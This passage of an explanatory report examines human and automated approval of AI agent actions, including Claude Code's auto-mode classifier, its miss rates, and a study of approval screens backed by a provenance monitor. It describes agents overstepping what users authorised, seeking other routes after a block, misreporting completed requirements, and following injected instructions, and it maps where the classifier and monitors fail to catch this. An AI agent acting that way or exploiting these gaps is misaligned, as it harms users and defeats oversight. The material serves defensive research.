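With the ordinary box, the share of people who responded fell by about half over 20 repetitions in both studies. But after a single repetition, 47% responded in one study and 28% in the other, although the software was nearly the same. Anthropic's 13.6% could shift just as much with a different group of people.

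Making people interact with the text helped in both studies. In 2014 the benefit seemed to persist with repetition, but in 2019 the response to the swipe box fell from 55% to 37%. The later experiment with money is harder to compare with the original because it changed both the method and the statistical analysis, as *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) points out.

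Both studies rewarded speed, lasted minutes and involved no danger. A 2018 field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, came closer to ordinary life. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rate apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Each app displayed a list of permissions, and the students were told to reject any app whose list included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording them at any time or selling their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these forbidden permissions before they started, and they knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that required them.

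At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so attention can decline even without many prompts. It partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, but not enough to offset the longer decline. Likewise, a reviewer late in a session with Claude Code might do better the next morning but would probably not return to their original level.

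Habituation may also help explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command early on. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know that the two are different. People who have dismissed thousands of cookie notices and update reminders may already be habituated when they see their first permission prompt. The carry-over was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as the routine commands.

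### Automation bias and rare targets

Testers may also have trusted the agent too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They learned that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

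Like those gauges, the text of a dangerous command is correct and in view, but it conflicts with the implied recommendation of an agent that has probably been right all session. Anthropic's study can't show how much this mattered, because every command appeared to come from the agent. An experiment could separate automation bias from habituation by telling half of the reviewers that a human colleague had written the commands.

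People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

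These percentages don't carry over to approvals, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image. But the same explanation may apply, since each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among possibly dozens of ordinary prompts. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, and the students knew which four to look for. Even after three weeks of habituation, they caught a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did.

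Some misses may be slips by people who have got used to repeating the same response. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the extra errors with rare targets largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in harder searches. This suggests that giving people a few seconds to cancel an approval would help those who notice the danger just as they click, but not those who never read the command.

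### Measuring one's own reviewers

An organisation can test how well its reviewers detect harmful requests by planting some of its own. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it and then reveals the test. A similar test for approvals could work as follows.

1. People who know the work write a set of requests that a reviewer should clearly refuse. They also write some that look unusual but are legitimate, and agree on the right answer to each before the test starts.
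2. The software that draws the approval screen displays these requests. It does not connect the "approve" button to any action, so a planted request can't do damage whatever the reviewer decides.
3. The software draws the position at random, so that some reviewers see a planted request among their first ten prompts and others after their fiftieth. This avoids the ambiguity in Anthropic's figures, because fast and slow reviewers are equally likely to get an early test.
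4. After each answer, the software reveals the test and returns to the real request. Otherwise someone may waste an afternoon investigating an attack that never happened.
5. The organisation counts the harmful requests that reviewers refused and the legitimate ones that they wrongly refused.

The second count in step 5 is needed to interpret the first. Suppose one team refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 legitimate ones, while another refuses 50 and 25. The second team detects more harmful requests, but partly because it refuses more of everything, and it would hold up a quarter of unusual but legitimate work. The announcement of Anthropic's study gives no comparable figure for the testers' wrongful refusals.

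The number of planted requests needed depends on the precision wanted. For a detection rate p and a margin of error E, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

The required number of requests is largest when p = 0.5, because p × (1 − p) peaks there. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 requests. If reviewers refuse 48 of the 96, their true detection rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many requests, about 384. Comparing early with late prompts also takes more requests, because splitting 96 evenly leaves 48 in each group, which widens each group's margin to about 14 points.

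The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is realistic if each request goes to a different person, as in Anthropic's study. If 12 reviewers each receive eight requests, a careless reviewer may miss all eight, which is weaker evidence than misses by eight different people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of requests per person and r measures how alike one person's answers are. With m = 8 and r = 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the organisation would need about 230 requests instead of 96. Reviewers will also read the next few requests more carefully after learning that one was a test, so those trials aren't independent either.

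That extra care complicates the measurement but may be useful in itself. In a 2007 follow-up on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Frequent planted requests might likewise help reviewers catch rare manipulated ones. But the organisation would be measuring reviewers who expect tests, and could not assume they would perform as well after the tests stopped. It should tell staff that it runs tests, but not when it will run them.

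The result also applies only to the kind of request planted. An organisation worried about both destructive commands and invoices like Nadia's needs to plant requests of both kinds and measure the detection rate for each kind separately.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

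These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. They would not normally cover an ordinary coding agent or a payment assistant like Nadia's. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

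Making reviewers aware of a risk may not make them review much more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use might explain part of it. The survey covered awareness of incidents, not of automation bias, so it is only indirect evidence about Article 14.

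Article 14 sets no detection rate that reviewers must reach. It requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Its most specific requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A provider could use results from planted requests as evidence that oversight works, but the article does not require such a test.

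## Claude Code's automated check in place of most approval prompts

The check that blocked 89% of the planted commands is part of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code runs most commands without asking the user. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews the commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

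### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or their organisation has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt for a person, and an allow rule is a standing permission. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run.
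2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project's working directory. Edits to a few protected files, such as the agent's own configuration, need the classifier's approval.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network operations.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons before it answers. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through some harmful actions that the first had flagged.

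The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. It also does not receive the tool results, because an outsider's instructions would arrive in them. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an injection.

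By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and force-pushing, which overwrites a code project's shared history. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes hard blocks, which no request can override, from soft blocks, which users can override by asking for that exact action. For example, users can authorise a force-push by asking Claude to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

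When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task, and the user can manually approve a retry of the blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

These limits resemble the cap on repeated requests discussed earlier. If each harmful attempt had an 11% chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 30% in three tries and 90% in 20. Verdicts on similar actions are unlikely to be independent, so the true figures are probably lower. But an agent that keeps looking for alternatives varies its attempts, and the limit of 20 lets it make many of them.

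### Evidence in favour

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
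| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, the detection rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands it did. Auto mode's advantage also grew over a session, because its block rate stayed flat while the testers' refusal rate fell.

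The planted commands may have been easy for the classifier to catch, though. They were clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the tester's request, and the classifier checks for that kind of mismatch.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026, drawn from those that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

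Both figures are rates among flagged sessions, so the comparison could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

The two groups may also have differed in their users and tasks. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, and that alone could make manual approval look worse. Auto mode sessions may have run longer, which would create more opportunities for harm and make auto mode look worse.

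Even in manual mode, a person did not review every command. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that ran without a prompt. This makes the comparison better evidence about manual mode as people use it than about careful human review.

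Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with no safeguards switched on, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode added.

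If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% despite zero successes, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 trials and the upper limit is closer to 4%.

Results for a rival system in the same test are more informative about automated review in general. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review, a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, so the automated reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

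### Overreach and ambiguous requests

Anthropic's own engineering post from March reports a weaker result. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

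In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push the user had never mentioned.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests whose purpose is clear but which leave open what the agent may touch, how much of it, or how risky the action is. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests are based on four tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build artifacts (the files a software build produces). The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the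 user had authorised.

By BestHub's counts, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions and allowed the other 115. Ji and colleagues give a miss rate of 70.3% for the actions the classifier reviewed, which implies that it passed 64 of those 115 and never received the other 51. Those 51 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by rule, so it would have allowed 36% of the unauthorised actions even with a perfect classifier.

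Anthropic lets these edits through because developers can review them later in the project's version history. But an edit can have the same effect as a command. When the agent lacked the expected tool for removing artifacts, it often edited the files that recorded the artifacts' state instead, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in that task.

The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% of the harmless ones in Anthropic's internal traffic. It therefore distinguished poorly between permitted and forbidden actions, and was not simply too lenient with ambiguous requests.

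### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft, Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands, Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach, Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The miss rate is higher for actions whose harm depends more on what the user meant. Sending passwords to a stranger's server is wrong under almost any request, but deleting 14 branches may be what the user wanted or far more than they wanted. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

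Auto mode's miss rate at an organisation depends on the mix of harmful proposals there. If auto mode misses 11% of blatant proposals and 81% of ambiguous ones, it misses 18% overall when nine in ten are blatant and 46% when half are.

But the ambiguous cases are fairly ordinary. In its March post, Anthropic gave "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of requests where auto mode should stop an agent from guessing, and AmPermBench tests both kinds of task.

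Results also differ because of how actions are labelled. According to BestHub, another Claude model labelled the actions in AmPermBench, with some human checking, and people can reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of 69 tasks based on documented incidents, instead uses fixed checks of whether the agent stayed on the intended target and within scope, though someone still has to decide beforehand what the intended target was.

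Since the spring, Anthropic has added default blocks for deleting resources that Claude did not create and the user did not name, and for actions on a shared computing cluster that go beyond the named target. It has also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, whose synthetic attacks got past the classifier 12% of the time before improvements and 7% afterwards. These changes may have lowered the miss rate on ambiguous requests, but most file edits inside a project still skip the classifier.

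AmPermBench did not test human reviewers. They might have done better than the automated check, because only the user knows what "old branches" meant. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task. A person who approves clearly dangerous commands out of habit may still object when the agent is about to delete the wrong branch, if they read the prompt.

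### Who should approve what

Anthropic's announcement of auto mode still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The earlier engineering post says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. An ask rule can require a person's approval for chosen actions, such as every push to a shared code project, because the classifier cannot approve actions the rule covers.

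Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, wants fewer approvals and firmer automatic limits. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. He offers no measurements, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits his description.

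Amazon's alternative has three layers: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. The first two do not depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action, so an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however reasonable the proposal looks. Generating permissions for the third requires interpreting what the user wants, which could be ambiguous in the same way as it is for auto mode's classifier. Whoever deploys the agent remains responsible for what it does.

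Brandwine also warns that an agent that is refused one route will look for another, and says Amazon gets much better results when it tells the agent why an action is off limits. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so it may have to guess which alternatives are safe.

Others would strengthen the approval itself. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, by a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, argues that people should approve consequential actions by touching such a key. The key produces a signature that is tied to that one request, proves who approved it, and is very hard to forge.

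The signature would help against a criminal who intercepts or fakes an approval. It would not have helped Anthropic's testers much, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading can touch a key the same way. Reserving the key for rare, important actions might make people pause, but the article gives no evidence of this.

These positions overlap. No one cited here wants a person to approve every command, and even AWS's guidance recommends human review for high-risk operations. The disagreement is mostly about whether to rely on a person's judgement for important actions or on a limit that holds even if everyone involved is wrong.

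### A manipulated proposal that fits the request

Auto mode is most likely to stop a manipulated action when the user never requested it. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can compare the proposed action with the user's messages and find that the user never asked for it, without seeing the page.

The same design makes it hard for the classifier to catch an action that fits the request but contains a false detail. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up. It also could not determine whether an outsider had supplied the name. If Nadia's payment assistant had a check of this kind, the classifier would receive her request to pay the invoice and then a transfer to the account ending in 7731, but nothing to suggest that the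 number was wrong. The probe would not flag the invoice, because it contains no instructions.

The classifier gives great weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular tool calls. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call, so they moved it elsewhere for the actual test. Deferring to users makes sense when they know what they are asking for, but it offers little protection to someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to make the request.

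Giving the classifier the web pages and invoices would expose it to the same manipulation as the agent. Anthropic has instead started to supply some facts from other sources. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Organisations can also list the code repositories, storage and internet domains they trust. The classifier ignores any such list in the project's own settings files, so a downloaded project cannot be used to add its own servers to the trusted list.

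Such a list provides a way to check destinations, as a supplier record does for bank accounts. The check is independent as long as nobody adds entries based on the content under suspicion. It cannot settle every detail, because a trusted server may still be the wrong place for a particular file, just as a genuine supplier's account is the wrong place for a payment that someone else should receive.

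If the classifier lacks such a fact, it will probably let a well-fitting proposal through without the user ever seeing it. The fallback to manual approval does not help, because it starts only after repeated blocks. An ask rule would send the proposal to a person, but that person may lack the same fact, as Nadia did.

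## Four approval screens compared on the same unsafe requests

The assistant's earlier steps could not have revealed Nadia Halder's real account number. In other cases, the agent's earlier steps do contain the missing fact, but a screen that shows only the next action leaves it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the external auditor may receive only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

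The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks all three will find nothing wrong. The request breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

The auditor example is a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to someone the user has ruled out, is evident from the request itself. Highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer catch a local violation, but not the one in the auditor example, where the recipient is correct.

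Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker, and the reviewer faces the same difficulty when they do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that overstep their permissions while pursuing the user's own task. A permitted tool call returns realistic details that make an unauthorised next step seem natural, although nothing tells the agent to take it.

### Keeping a history of each file

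Hossain and colleagues built a system to supply the missing history. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and does not use the agent's description of what it did. The log is an independent check on the agent assuming, as they do, that an attacker can control the documents, emails and tool results that the agent reads, but not the user's restriction or the recorder.

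From the log, a monitor works out which files the agent derived or copied from which others, and who has access to them. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it. If the agent writes a file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) stands for everything that z descends from, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file inherits the history of every input, even if none of that input's content ended up in it. This keeps a sensitive source in the history when data passes through an intermediate file. But the monitor can't decide the auditor example from a list of sources alone, because legitimate totals also come from raw invoice rows. It also has to compare the restriction with how the agent derived the outgoing file.

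Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

1. "Unknown", if the recorded history is incomplete.
2. "Violation", if the history is complete and the combined effect would break the user's restriction.
3. "Allowed", in all other cases.

If the file came from a program that the recorder does not cover, no recorded step would link it to raw invoice rows, but only because the recorder missed those steps. The monitor would not have enough evidence to return either "allowed" or "violation". With a verdict of "unknown", the reviewer would know that there is a gap to look into.

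Such a system can't trace some violations. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different free slots depending on whether a busy one is a confidential interview, its choice reveals something about the interview, even though each message contains only permitted information. The leak is visible only when someone compares two runs with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy ones. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind.

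### What the reviewers saw

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

1. The first gave a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt.
2. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
3. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of what the agent had done.
4. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the combined consequence. The restriction came first, in the user's own words. Below it, the file's history appeared beside the pending transfer. A statement directly above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The screen highlighted the logged steps behind this statement, and the reviewer could open them.

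The log on the third screen already included the step in which the agent selected raw rows. The fourth screen only connected that step to the pending transfer. It did not call the transfer a violation, because that would have given its reviewers a fact the others lacked. Any difference in results between these two screens should therefore come from how the information was arranged.

Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones, 960 in total. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

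| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. But the median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the short description, and participants rated the work as more demanding (44.3 against 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire). Rearranging the facts saved about five seconds per decision, though it hardly changed the workload rating, which was 43.0 for the fourth screen.

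Someone who handles 50 requests a day at these speeds would spend about 14 minutes on them with the first screen and 28 with the fourth. The extra time may be acceptable for requests to send files outside a company, but probably not for routine commands in a coding session.

Participants approved fewer cumulative violations with the fourth screen than with the log (22 versus 29 of 80), and fewer local violations (7 versus 10 of 40). In the 12-step tasks, where a log takes the most work to piece together, they approved 13 of 60 violations with the fourth screen and 20 of 60 with the log.

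The two screens did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 of 30 approved on each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The groups are small and overlap, so the results can guide further study but can't establish how large each effect is.

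Participants approved seven local violations on the fourth screen, even though the problem was visible in the request itself and the user's restriction was on the same screen. A better arrangement of evidence therefore can't prevent every mistake.

### The uncertain difference between the last two screens

Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the fourth screen, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for task type, task length and trial order, and allowed for differences between participants and between scenarios. They estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Given their model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval).

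The interval is wide because the difference consists of only ten decisions. If all the decisions were independent, the usual formula would give a margin of about 11 points either way, which is more than the difference. The true margin is wider because each participant judged six unsafe requests, so the decisions aren't independent.

A study would need about 450 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points. It would need even more if each participant judged several requests. The evidence for an improvement from the first screen to the third is stronger, because the difference is 22.5 points and the same simple formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points.

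The researchers also did not preregister their analysis, which would have meant publicly committing to it before they saw the data. Skipping that step makes it easier to settle on a comparison that happens to look good, and they describe the results as exploratory. The volunteers came from social media communities, were unpaid and had nothing to lose by approving a harmful request. They also judged restrictions set by other people. A user who wrote the restriction "summary totals only" might be quicker to notice a file of raw rows.

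Half of the requests were malicious, far more than in ordinary use. When such requests are rare, users would probably get into the habit of approving, which would raise the unsafe approval rate on all four screens and might erase some of the differences between them.

Because most requests are legitimate, even a modest fall in their approval rate adds many wrong refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, reviewers with the study's rates would approve five or six harmful requests on the first screen and two or three on the fourth. They would also wrongly refuse about 82 legitimate requests on the first screen and 140 on the fourth. The fourth screen would therefore prevent about three more harmful actions but add nearly 60 wrong refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a leak of confidential records and repeating a wrongly refused request takes a minute.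 The fall in legitimate approvals is uncertain, however, particularly between the last two screens, where the difference is two decisions.

### When the monitor misses a violation

The participants always saw correct statements about the consequence. A deployed system would have to produce those statements itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers. Of 120 violations, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 matching legitimate actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. Like the human reviewers, it did worse on cumulative violations, detecting 69 of 80, compared with 38 of 40 local ones. The cases were scripted variations on 24 attack templates, so they provide less evidence than 120 unrelated attacks would.

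If the monitor misses a violation, the approval screen won't show the consequence. In the auditor example, the reviewer might see report.csv going to an approved recipient, with no mention of raw rows. The reviewer could then be worse off than someone reading the plain log, because the reassuring layout gives them less reason to investigate.

A fairly small share of misses by the monitor could cancel the benefit of the fourth screen. As a rough calculation, if reviewers approved 24.2% of the violations that the monitor detects, as in the study, and all of the 10.8% that it misses or can't judge, the overall unsafe approval rate would be 0.892 × 24.2% + 10.8%, or about 32.4%. That is almost exactly the rate with the log. If reviewers treated "unknown" as a warning and approved only 24.2% of those violations too, the overall rate would be about 28.6%. These figures only illustrate the possible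 effect, because the two tests used different cases.

The monitor also depends on complete records. Without the links between files, it detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. It detected 51 when some events were missing from the record, and 60 when the attacks were adapted to it. Removing the comparison with the user's restriction reduced detection the most, to 30, and tripled false alerts on legitimate actions from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning that an action is "sensitive" is therefore a poor substitute for checking what this user has forbidden.

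The same monitor can block actions without a human decision. Hossain and colleagues tested two small open-weights models with a gate that stopped every action the monitor labelled "violation" or "unknown". Without the gate, the two agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With it, they did so in six and seven. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks with the gate. When part of the record was missing, the monitor returned more "unknown" verdicts, and only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed.

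On these figures, the gate let through a far smaller share of harmful actions than the human reviewers did, although the tests are too different to compare directly. If the monitor can already detect that a transfer breaks the rule, there seems little reason for a person to work it out again from the consequence statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving the clear cases to the gate and sending the "unknown" ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. People would then review the cases the gate cannot decide, but these are also the hardest, and the study did not measure how well people judge them.

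### Faster reading and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people surer of a wrong decision. In the final experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-searching agent's answers were correct. The ordinary display was a long record of the agent's steps, called a trace, with screenshots. The new display added a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence.

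When participants rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The estimates are very imprecise because there were so few participants, and the interval for this rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants were also checking finished answers rather than approving actions in advance.

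The false confidence may have come partly from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers added these marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two designs.

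The recorder in the four-screen study avoids one of these problems because it doesn't use the agent's claims. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better on the fourth screen than with the log. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 against 0.164 (lower is better). But those participants never saw a wrong statement. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to test whether reviewers catch them. Until then, this improvement has been shown only for a monitor that makes no mistakes.

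Other work on displays is more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten recorded sessions of coding agents. They understood the sessions and located errors better and faster with a visual trace than with the agent's ordinary log. In *DiLLS* (2026), a layered summary of what agents had done raised users' average confidence in the faults they identified from 3.42 to 4.50, though greater confidence is an improvement only if users are also right more often.

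The effort needed to check a claim may matter most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This favours the fourth screen's links to individual log entries. A reviewer can test the claim about raw rows by opening one or two entries instead of reconstructing the whole session, but they still have to choose to open them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, which suggest that people check a few places and rely on rules of thumb.

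### Asking for reasons before approval

Another approach is to make reviewers do some of the thinking before they can click approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes asking them at important moments, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It also suggests having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they see first.

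In the auditor example, a reviewer might answer that report.csv contains only totals. They would then know what to check, and on the third or fourth screen they could look for the step that created the file. The first screen shows no history, so they would need to open the file itself. If the question had led Nadia to write that the account belonged to Halder, she might have realised that she had taken this from the invoice.

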